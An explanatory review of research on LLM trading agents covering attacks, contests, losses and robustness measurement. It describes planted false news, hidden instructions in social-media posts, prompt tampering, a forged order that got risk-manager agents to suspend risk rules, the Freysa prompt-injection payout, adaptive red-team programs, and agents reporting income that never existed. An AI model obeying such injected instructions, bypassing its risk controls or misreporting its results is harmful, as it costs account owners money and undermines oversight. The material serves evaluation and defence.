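In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed false signals through a team of agents. One analyst read social media, one read news and one read company fundamentals, and a coordinator combined their views. The researchers planted posts that made up between 15% and 75% of what the social-media analyst read. The agents used GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares in a replay of November 2021.

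Posts that were always negative lowered the social-media analyst's forecast score by 0.78 when they made up 15% of what it read, and by 1.41 when they made up 75%. The coordinator's score fell by about half as much because the other two analysts had read nothing false.

The researchers then compared this team with a single agent that read all three sources, and with teams that had more than one coordinator. The ranges below cover all five shares of planted posts:

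| Structure | Change in final forecast score | Change in the month's return (points) | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −5.2 to −6.2 | −6.8 to −8.7 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.6 to −4.4 | +0.9 to −6.2 |
| Two coordinators that exchange views | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.3 to −2.4 | +3.2 to −3.1 |
| One bullish and one bearish coordinator | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.1 to −1.3 | +0.3 to +5.5 |
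| Three coordinators with overlapping tasks | −0.31 to −0.41 | +0.1 to −1.1 | +0.4 to +2.3 |

The single agent did worst on every measure. When the researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, the single agent again had the largest falls in forecast score and Sharpe ratio, but the team with one coordinator lost more of its return than the single agent once planted posts made up 60% or more of what the social-media analyst read. The Sharpe ratios are much less reliable than the forecasts. They are annual figures calculated from one month, and even planted posts with no consistent direction raised the team's ratio by between 0.4 and 2.0. The returns also depend on how Apple's price moved that month, and negative posts might have helped in a falling market.

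The forecasts don't support the researchers' claim that the bullish and bearish coordinators limited the spread of the false signal, since the final score fell about as much as it did with one ordinary coordinator. The account lost less, but that may be because of how these forecasts happened to translate into trades.

### Four roles and four structures

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (August 2026) considers two adversaries. One can only plant material on the web, while the other can also tamper with the prompt of an agent inside the team. The team has analysts, researchers who argue for and against buying, a trader, and a risk manager with the final say. It ran on GPT-4.1 and traded four large stocks and Bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026. The success rates count only changes to the trade the attacker wanted:

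| Attack | Role | Attacker wants a sale | Attacker wants a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news in 10% of articles | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Hidden instructions in 10% of posts | Social-media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Prompt to argue for one side | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Prompt to reverse the analysts' advice | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Forged order to suspend risk rules | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

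The risk manager's result shows the danger of letting one agent both enforce the safety rules and make the final decision. Each role faced a different attack, so the result doesn't show that risk managers are easier to fool. An outsider who can only publish articles would also struggle to match it, since replacing 80% of the news with false articles only raised the success rate for purchases from 19.1% to 30.6%.

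The researchers then simplified the team to three analysts and tried four ways of reaching a decision. These are the results for false news:

| Structure | GPT-4.1, sale | GPT-4.1, purchase | Qwen3-235B, sale | Qwen3-235B, purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading the others' | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
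| One agent combines the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Under majority voting, false news triggered purchases more easily than sales. With GPT-4.1, at least one of the two honest analysts already voted to buy on 44.6% of the days when the attack could change the decision. One misled analyst was then enough to complete a majority, which almost exactly accounts for the 44.2% success rate for purchases. Honest votes to sell were rare, so a misled analyst that voted to sell was usually outvoted. When false news reached two of the three analysts, the success rate for purchases rose to 68.7%.

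The paper concludes that "no architecture is inherently robust", which is fair because no structure was best for both models and both directions of attack. But when the attacker wanted a purchase, every team structure did better than a single agent. Averaged over three attacks, the attacker succeeded 29% to 48% of the time against GPT-4.1 teams, compared with 70% against a single agent. For Qwen3, the rates were 60% to 82% against teams and 88% against a single agent, though these are based on far fewer decisions.

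How often attacks changed decisions was again a poor guide to losses. Attacks on the risk manager succeeded 97% of the time, but the typical successful attack caused no loss, often because a buy order has no effect on an account that is already fully invested. Without an attack, the voting team earned the most, beating a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 points. It issued a buy order on only 11 of 305 occasions, so it probably gained by staying out of falling markets. False news erased nearly all of that advantage, probably by pushing the team into those markets.

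### Why the studies seem to disagree

One study finds an aggregator highly protective, another finds that extra coordinators help, and the third finds no structure reliable. These are the main differences between them:

| | Wang and Saxena | Sua and colleagues | *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analysts read | The same feed | Different sources | Different sources |
| What the attacker changes | News | Social-media posts | News, posts or an agent's prompt |
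| What counts as damage | Any change of action | Changes in forecasts and returns | A change to the attacker's chosen trade |

Differences in the type of attack explain much of the disagreement. When attackers could only plant false news, they succeeded 5.6% and 23.6% of the time against the GPT-4.1 team in which one agent combines the reports. One rate is below and the other above the 9% for Wang and Saxena's aggregator. The same team failed about 60% of the time when the researchers tampered with an analyst's prompt, which requires more access than posting news. The model matters too, since false news worked much better against the Qwen3 version of the team.

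The scoring explains less. Rescoring changed Wang and Saxena's results by at most nine points, far less than the gap between the aggregator and the debate. But Sua and colleagues score forecasts and returns, which cannot be converted into a success rate.

**Independent sources** were neither necessary nor enough for good results in these tests. Wang and Saxena's aggregator worked even though all its analysts read the same feed, and the single agent in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* did badly even though it had three sources. Independent sources should still help in principle, because a false post about the finance chief is less convincing if two other analysts find no sign of it. None of the studies measured this effect by keeping the structure the same and varying only whether the analysts shared a source.

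Discussion among agents doesn't always produce a false consensus. GPT-4.1 analysts were harder to mislead into buying when they read one another's reports than when a single agent combined the reports, but the reverse was true for Qwen3 analysts. Wang and Saxena's result for debate may therefore depend on the model and on how the debate ends. All three studies used models from 2024 and 2025.

### Separate agents that read the same feed

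Agents with different owners can also make the same mistake at the same time without communicating. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly seven models trade when each is given 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then checked whether the remaining parts moved together across models.

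If *N* agents have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second doesn't. In this test, one model's variance was 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. Averaging 100 independent models would have reduced the variance to about 0.0002. With the measured correlation, it can't fall below about half its original value, however many agents there are.

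More capable models were more alike, while models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. This suggests that using several companies' models gives less protection than expected. But the remainders aren't all errors. The scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and capable models may have responded to these in similar, sensible ways. Averaging five answers per scenario also hides some of the randomness in individual orders.

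There is evidence of disagreement as well. *TrustTrade* found that agents on GPT-4o-mini often made different decisions under identical market conditions.

Agreement can also be useful. When Ross and colleagues put LLM traders into a simulated market with accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of LLM traders grew. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only LLM traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test combines false evidence with instructions. No agent saw a dissenting view.

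### From similar trades to a crash

Wang and Saxena's other paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, has the most direct measurement of agents reacting together. They gave each of three 2026 models 300 shares in a company and an unsourced headline saying the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating it. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold. When a model sold, it nearly always sold all its shares.

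The models agreed less about real hoaxes. All three always sold on the fake Emulex press release. When given the false Associated Press report of explosions at the White House with President Obama's name removed, DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold, but Luna almost always held its shares and usually responded that the report needed confirmation. With the name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often mentioned the 2013 hack, so it seems to have remembered the hoax instead of judging the claim.

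Wang and Saxena then used the measured decisions in a simulated market for one asset worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and sold everything in one order. They counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash. After the false headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs, 200 in 92%, and 300 in every run.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the assumptions:

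- When agents made decisions at widely varying intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs instead of all of them.
- When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, though 400 always did.
- When the agents had five different investing styles, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 4% of runs.
- In a market with twice as many traders who buy when the price is too low, 200 agents never caused a crash.

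Mixing the three models made almost no difference, because all of them usually sold on this headline.

Agents can also deepen a price fall that nobody planned. A large sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, because the agents sold once they were losing money. Luna's agents ignored price movements and added nothing to the fall.

The agents' decisions to sell were measured, but the crashes were inferred from a market model. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and no company denies the report during the hour. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to make a crash certain. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those accounts would all have to own the same stock, read the same headline and sell within minutes of each other. Nobody has published how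 many do. *Agentic Trading* calls such crashes "mechanistically plausible", and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

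## Live trading contests and recorded losses

In live tests, agents trade at current prices, sometimes with real money, and nobody plants false information. Most of the agents have done badly, but their returns are a poor measure of how well they resist manipulation.

### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. In its first season, which ended on November 3, 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. A perpetual future is a contract that follows an asset's price, never expires, and lets traders bet more than they have deposited. Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and DeepSeek second with $10,489, according to ForkLog. The other four models lost money, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than half of their starting $10,000 (Head Topics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha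 Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*).

The next season moved to US technology stocks for two weeks. Eight models received $10,000 apiece in each of four contests. In one contest, the models were told to trade defensively, and in another they saw their rivals' results. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that together they lost about a third of the $320,000, and that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit.

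Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12% (ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*). The other seven models had only two profitable accounts between them. If the six profitable accounts had been distributed at random among the 32, the chance of at least one model making money in all four contests would have been about 1 in 300. But the accounts traded similar stocks over the same two weeks, so a single good bet could have produced all four of Grok's profits.

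Trading styles differed widely. In the contest where the models could see their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418.

On November 27, 2026, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) still counted only these two seasons, so Alpha Arena's results come from models of 2025.

### Other live benchmarks

Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each model managed one simulated account with 15 US stocks and another with ten questions on the prediction market Polymarket. It read current prices and news summaries, then decided how to divide the money. These are six of the results:

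| Model | Return on stocks | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.3% | −33.7% |
| o3 | +6.0% | −54.8% |
| GPT-5 | +5.3% | −24.0% |
| Grok 4 | +4.3% | +7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +3.6% | +20.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | +1.8% | −57.6% |

All 21 models made money on stocks, and 17 lost money on Polymarket. Doing well in one market didn't predict doing well in the other. Models that people rated highly as chatbots did no better on stocks and tended to do worse on Polymarket.

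The researchers also recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. Longer delays generally lowered returns, which they take as evidence that the agents respond to current information. The evidence is weak for stocks, where decisions delayed by two days did slightly better than undelayed ones.

Agent Market Arena compares agent designs as well as models. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) used it to test four designs with five models each in August and September 2025. The agents made one decision a day on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and ETH, using simulated money. Only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset outperformed buying the asset and holding it, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell. None of the 20 combinations that traded Tesla matched its 47% rise. These results don't support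 the paper's conclusion that LLM agents consistently outperform buying and holding.

Qian and colleagues also conclude that an agent's design matters more than its model. GPT-4.1's results on Tesla support this, with a 41% gain in one design and a 39% loss in another. However, in one of the four designs, all five models earned exactly the same return on any given asset. Either the models made the same decisions every day, or the choice of model had no effect on that design's trades. The published formula for returns also omits trading costs and assigns a zero return to days when an agent holds, although the paper describes holding as keeping the current position.

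*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models current prices, a record of their holdings and a set of tools, and left them to search the web for any other information. The models traded US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. Most had poor returns and managed risk badly.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a live currency-trading test in which results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had come second in Alpha Arena's first season. Models that traded more often didn't reliably earn more.

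Business Standard also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

### Thousands of agents on one model

A much larger record comes from two services whose operator published its own data. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with real ETH. Over 21 days in February and March 2026, an agent running on Qwen3-235B traded 12 meme coins for each account. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value.

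Fees may explain much of this. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling with the whole account cost about 4.5%. Fifteen of these round trips would halve an account even if prices never moved. Users still withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited, which suggests large accounts lost less than small ones or left some of their money untraded.

On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. This is evidence from live trading of the herding that Wang and Saxena simulated, although these agents had only 12 tokens to choose from. A true ledger record could again mislead here, because purchases from 1,544 separately funded accounts look like broad demand even though the same model made all the decisions.

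On the second service, agents traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. They made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of small traders on the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may include too many successful traders.

Barton and colleagues trace many of the losses to the agents' own mistakes and to the software around them:

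- The agents typically took positions five times as large as the money behind them, however volatile the market was. Forced closures ended 0.7% of positions opened in the calmest conditions and 4.3% of those opened in the most volatile. Most of these accounts were simulated, and the real exchange's stricter rules would have closed positions sooner and more often.
- One agent followed a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.
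- Agents reported income from a kind of payment that the simulated accounts never made.
- A software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exit orders over one 48-hour period.

The on-screen display also affected what the agents bought. The service showed them the three assets that had risen most, and they chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. Someone who pushed up an asset's price enough to put it on the list might therefore attract agents without publishing any false news, though Barton and colleagues didn't test this.

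### What a month of returns can show

An invented example shows how little a month of trading reveals about skill. Suppose an agent beats the market by 10% a year on average, and its lead over the market varies with a standard deviation of 20% a year. Over one month:

- Its average lead is 10% ÷ 12 = 0.83%.
- The standard deviation of its lead is 20% ÷ √12 = 5.77%.

If the leads follow a normal distribution, the agent beats the market in about 56% of months, compared with 50% for an agent with no skill. After *T* years, the total lead averages 10% × *T*, with a standard deviation of 20% × √*T*. The average lead takes 16 years to reach twice the standard deviation, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

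Contests add to the problem because the winner gets the attention. If eight agents with no skill traded independently with the same variability, the best would beat the market by about 8% in an average month.

Crypto returns are even more variable. In Agent Market Arena's data, ETH had an annual volatility of about 72%, or about 21% over a month. Qwen's winning gain of 22% in Alpha Arena's first season was about the size of an ordinary monthly movement in ETH. The contest also allowed leverage, which magnifies gains and losses.

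Small differences in timing can also affect results. Barton and colleagues ran pairs of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21. In another, one gained $9 and the other lost $75.

**Market direction** is easy to mistake for skill. In tests on historical data, Wang estimated how much of each agent's return came from holding the market or certain kinds of stock, such as fast-growing companies. The remainder, called alpha, might reflect skill at choosing stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. All six models lost less than the market on average in 2022, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash.

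In Wang's tests, a year was too short to detect moderate skill. The typical standard error of alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would need an alpha of about 14% a year for a single run to be distinguishable from chance. The uncertainty is greater in a two-month contest.

Models can remember the outcomes in tests on historical data, a problem that live trading avoids. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For periods after its training data ended, its guesses were much less closely related to what happened, and the relationship could have been due to chance. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites the finding in *Profit Mirage* that even the best agents lost at least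 half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended.

Historical tests can also give a trading rule news before it was published. Wang tested a simple rule that bought stocks after good company news and sold them short after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule traded on evening headlines at that afternoon's closing prices and earned an average of 0.32% per trade. When he used the actual publication times and traded at the next market opening, it lost 0.067%.

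Trading costs can turn a reported profit into a loss. *LiveTradeBench* doesn't model how orders are filled. The simulated accounts in Barton and colleagues' second service paid trading fees, but they always traded at the displayed price and didn't make or receive the regular payments that real holders of perpetual futures make to one another. They still lost $217,000 in about seven weeks, so real accounts making the same trades might have lost more.

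*The Alpha Illusion*, by Ye, Han and colleagues (2026), combines these objections. They argue, in a conclusion quoted in harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, that public evidence can't yet separate real predictive ability from leaked information, omitted costs and the noise of short tests. They also argue that better tests wouldn't solve everything, because a model that sounds confident hasn't necessarily estimated a probability that anyone could trade on. Their argument concerns agents that make the whole trading decision, and they recommend instead using LLMs to extract information from documents and leaving forecasts, position sizes and orders to separate systems.

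### What returns leave out

Even if returns reliably measured trading skill, they wouldn't show how well an agent resists deception. To measure that, researchers would need to know which of the items the agent read were false and what it would have done without them. An agent can also profit from being misled. The accounts that Wang and Saxena fed false good news profited from it on average.

Some contests keep out much of the false information that agents would meet elsewhere. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that the models in Alpha Arena's first season traded using only numerical data. A fake press release could affect them only by moving prices, so the season's results don't measure how the models judge news.

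In Agent Market Arena, experts check the daily news summaries before the agents receive them. This makes the contest fairer but easier than trading on a real feed. The check may also miss false reports. In the published quality test, two reviewers checked whether 40 summaries had the right date, covered the main events and avoided adding bias. These criteria don't cover whether the original report was true, so an accurate summary of a hoax could pass all three. The reviewers found seven date problems, mostly because a link was current but the article behind it was a day or two old.

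The agents in *AI-Trader* search the open web and could easily come across false pages. But a poor return wouldn't show whether an agent had believed a false page, misread a true one or made a reasonable bet that failed.

Researchers also can't repeat a live contest with a false post removed, and a model released next year will trade in a different market.

### Agents in ordinary brokerage accounts

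Business Standard reports that large financial firms use LLMs to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, but generally still keep a person involved when real money is at stake. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told the outlet that LLMs can't make money by themselves and need extensive software and data around them to have a chance.

Retail brokers such as Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com have gone further. Wang and Saxena describe a Robinhood trial that connects customers' accounts to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents use other companies' tools. Robinhood had roughly 150,000 agent accounts in September 2026, judging by a comparison in Wang and Saxena's study of simulated crashes.

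The broker only carries out the outside agent's orders, so it may see a sale but not the headline that prompted it. According to Wang and Saxena, US lawmakers have begun pressing the Securities and Exchange Commission on how it will supervise the risks.

Many of these agents may share the same software. Head Topics reports that TradingAgents, a free set of trading agents, has 124,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and warns that bots built on it could enter and leave the market together. A star is only a bookmark, so the figure doesn't show how many people trade with the software.

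### How agents have lost money

The documented losses have several causes:

| Case | Loss | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | About $100,000 in ETH | Stolen access |
| Freysa | $47,000 | Injected instructions |
| Alpha Arena's stock season, 2025 | About a third of $320,000 | The agents' own trading |
| Barton and colleagues' meme-coin accounts, 2026 | About half of the median account | The agents' own trading, and fees |

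AIXBT is a crypto agent that controlled funds. Head Topics reports that a hacker got into its dashboard and transferred ETH. This was a failure of account security, so a model better at recognizing false news wouldn't have prevented it.

Someone used deceptive instructions to make Freysa's agent pay out the prize money it held. This was prompt injection against a prize fund rather than a trading account, so the case shows little about how agents handle market information.

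The trading losses are harder to classify. According to Azhang, the agents in Alpha Arena traded too often, at the wrong times and with the wrong position sizes. Bad luck may also have caused some of the losses, and false information could have contributed to some trades without anyone noticing.

None of these cases shows an LLM agent losing money because of false market information alone. In the closest real case, two brothers used bait transactions to obtain $25 million from trading bots, but those bots were conventional programs.

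This doesn't mean such losses are rare. A theft leaves a transfer to a stranger's address, which the owner is likely to notice and report, but an agent that acts on a false report makes an ordinary-looking trade through its usual broker. A customer who sees only the order and the loss would probably blame the market. To identify the cause, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read before the trade, evidence that the report was false, and some reason to think the agent wouldn't have traded anyway.

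## How robustness can be measured

A controlled experiment can show whether an agent would have made the same trade without a false report.

### Building the test

Researchers first save a snapshot of everything the agent will read, including prices, news and its own account. They record the agent's normal decision, add one false item without changing anything else, and run the agent several times to see how often the decision changes. To test the effect of outdated information, they can instead replace a current price with an hour-old one.

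For one false item in one situation, Wang and Saxena define the attack success rate as

(1/*R*) × Σ 1[*dᵣ* ≠ *d₀*],

where *R* is the number of runs, *d₀* is the normal decision and *dᵣ* is the decision in run *r*. The bracketed term is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match. They then average over items and stocks. The prices at which the agent would later close the position don't count as part of the decision, since they vary slightly from run to run. In 95.1% of the successful runs the action itself changed, and in the rest only the number of shares did.

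This rate doesn't show that the false claim caused the changes. For that, the test needs controls:

- **No item.** Rerunning the agent with nothing added measures random variation, which was absent for Wang and Saxena's agent but reversed 17% of the opposing stock forecasts in Zhang and Stadie's test.
- **A neutral item.** This has the same length and format as the false one but no bearing on the trade, such as a report that the company has repainted its offices. It measures the effect of adding any text at all. Wang and Saxena didn't include one, and they acknowledge that their rates describe the whole added block of text.
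- **A genuine item of the same form.** If the false item reports an arrest, this one should report a real event of similar importance. It shows whether the agent responds to news it ought to act on.

Suppose researchers collect 200 decisions in each of the first three conditions below:

| Condition | Changed decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No item | 4 | 2% |
| Neutral item | 20 | 10% |
| False item | 90 | 45% |

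The raw attack success rate is 45%. Subtracting the 10% rate for neutral items leaves 35 percentage points attributable to the false claim. The 2% rate from random variation should not be subtracted as well, because the runs with a neutral item already include that variation. The rate for genuine items should not be subtracted either, because reacting to real news is not an error.

If the 200 decisions are independent, the standard error of the 35-point difference is

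√(0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 4.1 points,

which gives a 95% interval of about 27 to 43 points.

When the agent has to find the false item itself, researchers also measure how often it does. They call this exposure but calculate it differently. Zhang and Stadie measure the share of runs in which the false article reached the model, while Liu and colleagues measure the share of retrieved items that were false. If an agent retrieves 20 items in every run and exactly one of them is false, exposure is 100% by the first definition and 5% by the second.

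### Why a low attack rate isn't enough

Here are three invented agents and how often each acts on true and false reports:

| Agent | Acts on true reports | Acts on false reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| C | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

Agent B has the lowest attack rate, but only because it never acts on news, much like the models in *TraderBench* that probably made few trades. Agent A acts on most reports whether they are true or not, and only agent C distinguishes true reports from false ones.

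Suppose 80 of the next 100 reports are true. Agent A acts on 56 true reports and 12 false ones, so 18% of its trades rest on false news. Agent C acts on 48 true reports and 2 false ones, so 4% of its trades do. C makes eight fewer good trades than A and ten fewer bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a good trade earns and how much a bad one loses.

The difference between the two rates is also an incomplete score. An agent that acted on 95% of true reports and 45% of false ones would match C's 50-point difference while acting on more than four times as many false reports. Evaluations therefore need to give both rates.

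In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this kind of pairing outside finance. They wrote 196 false notices asking for payments, passwords or changes of plan, and matched each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organization. Qwen3-14B carried out 99% of the harmful requests and 100% of the legitimate ones, so it resembles agent A. Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 29% and 89%, which is closer to agent C. A warning lowered Gemini's rates to 7% and 48%. Measuring only the harmful requests would miss that the difference between the two rates also shrank, from 60 points to 41.

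### Ways a test can mislead

**Marking the false item** can make a model look immune. In most of their experiments, Wang and Saxena added the false item at the end of the news under a label that identified it as adversarial. They then tested four models with the same items placed first in the feed as ordinary headlines:

| Model | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |
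| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |

A real attacker wouldn't label a fake, so the second column is a better guide than the results with marked items, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems completely safe. But the item's position changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Wang and Saxena's main result of 62% also comes from marked items, so it may be too low. They didn't test injected instructions without the label, so it is unknown whether those would also have worked better.

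Asking an agent whether it trusts an item can change what it does next. Kanaan and colleagues normally had each model rate a notice's credibility before acting. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's rose from 29% to 48%. Credibility ratings are also a poor substitute for observing actions, because models still took the harmful action on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model.

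**Best-of-five scoring**, often called Pass@5, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the score for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An agent that is right 60% of the time then scores about 99% with five attempts. But if it makes five irreversible transfers, the chance that all five are right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

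In the CAIA benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.3% on one attempt and 62.4% on the best of five. Dai and colleagues say that such a model is essentially guessing. They are right that best-of-five scores are unsuitable when a single error can't be undone, but the scores don't fit pure guessing. If the model had a 39.3% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, it would have solved about 92% of them within five attempts. It apparently failed all five attempts on more than a third of the questions and was right more often than not on the others.

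Repeated attempts can make an attack look more effective than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. In one comparison, by Huang and colleagues, one method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts at each, while another succeeded on 31% with a single attempt at each. With 392 independent attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases.

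Repeated attempts to mislead an agent can be realistic, because someone who posts false news can post again. An agent that falls for 10% of false reports has an 88% chance of falling for at least one of 20, if the attempts are independent. Researchers should state the number of attempts and give every method and agent the same number.

**LLM judges** can disagree about identical answers. *TraderBench* had three models score the same answers by GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash gave the answers on finding financial facts 78.2 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 49.4, a gap of 29 points. The crypto trading scores, which software calculates from the account's performance, differed by only 0.3 points.

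A judge can also create a difference between two agents that are equally easy to mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

*t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true attack success rate, *t* is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognizes, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose *α* is 50% for both agents. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for the first agent, the reported rate is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% for the second, it is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time about each agent, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy does depend heavily on the combination of attack and model.

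Tests of trading agents often don't need an LLM judge, because software can check the order log to see whether an agent bought, sold or held. A judge is more useful for deciding whether an agent's explanation expressed doubt about a report. Researchers who use one for this should compare a sample of its verdicts with human verdicts for each model and each kind of attack.

**Repeated runs** can make a result look more certain than it is. Wang and Saxena's false report of an arrest changed the decision on all 15 stocks, in all ten runs. Treating the 150 runs as independent would give a 95% interval of 98% to 100%. But an agent that falls for a report about a stock once will usually do so again, so the researchers counted each stock once. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 15 successes out of 15 is *p*¹⁵. The lower limit is the value at which this chance is 2.5%:

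*p* = 0.025^(1/15) ≈ 78%.

The interval is therefore 78% to 100%. Even this doesn't cover other market conditions, because all 15 decisions come from the same trading day.

The earlier example with 200 decisions has the same problem. If they come from 20 situations with ten identical runs each, there are only 20 independent observations per condition, and the interval around the 35-point difference widens from 27–43 points to roughly 10–60. Testing new situations therefore adds much more information than repeating the same ones.

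**Fixed attacks** don't adapt to the defence they face. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how several defences reduced attack success to near zero on fixed sets of attacks, which people then mistook for resistance to attackers in general. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models with an attacker that adapts to the defence, and found that fixed tests often overestimate how well defences work. Tests with an adapting attacker can also miss weaknesses. *AutoDojo* cites work on image recognition in which researchers broke 13 defences that had already been tested this way.

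Evidence from trading is more limited. Liu and colleagues' program, AutoRedTrader, changed the agent's decision on 16 of 60 days when the program could learn from earlier results and on 13 when it couldn't. A difference of three days is too small to show that learning helped. The feedback also has to be something a real attacker could get. Someone posting about a stock usually can't see how a private account responds, but on a public blockchain an attacker who knows an agent's wallet address can watch its trades.

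### Decisions, forecasts and money

**Decision change** is the easiest outcome to trace to the false item, but it depends on what the agent already planned to do. Wang and Saxena gave their agent eight false items about each of five stocks. When it owned no shares, the items changed 58% of its decisions. When it already owned the stock, they changed none, because the agent was about to sell anyway. Testing only the case where it owned the stock would have made the agent look perfectly robust. Researchers should vary what the agent owns and report results for each starting position.

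**Forecast shift** is how far the agent's estimate moves. In one case from Lu and Zhang, five false articles raised the forecast probability that China would lift its bitcoin ban by June 30 from 0.15 to 0.85. A test that counts only forecasts crossing 0.5 would treat this the same as a move from 0.49 to 0.51. It would also miss a move from 0.15 to 0.45, which can change a trade. If a contract that pays $1 costs $0.30, an agent would bet against the event at 0.15 and on it at 0.45. But an average shift can include many movements too small to act on. Zhang and Stadie addressed this by setting in advance the smallest predicted price move that a user would trade on.

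**Money lost** is what the account's owner cares about most, but it is a noisy measure of deception. Liu and colleagues tried removing parts of AutoRedTrader, and the agent's returns did not follow the number of changed decisions:

| Version | Days with a changed decision | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Complete program | 16 of 60 | +22.27% |
| Without learning from results | 13 of 60 | +40.13% |
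| Without rewriting the style | 11 of 60 | +21.64% |

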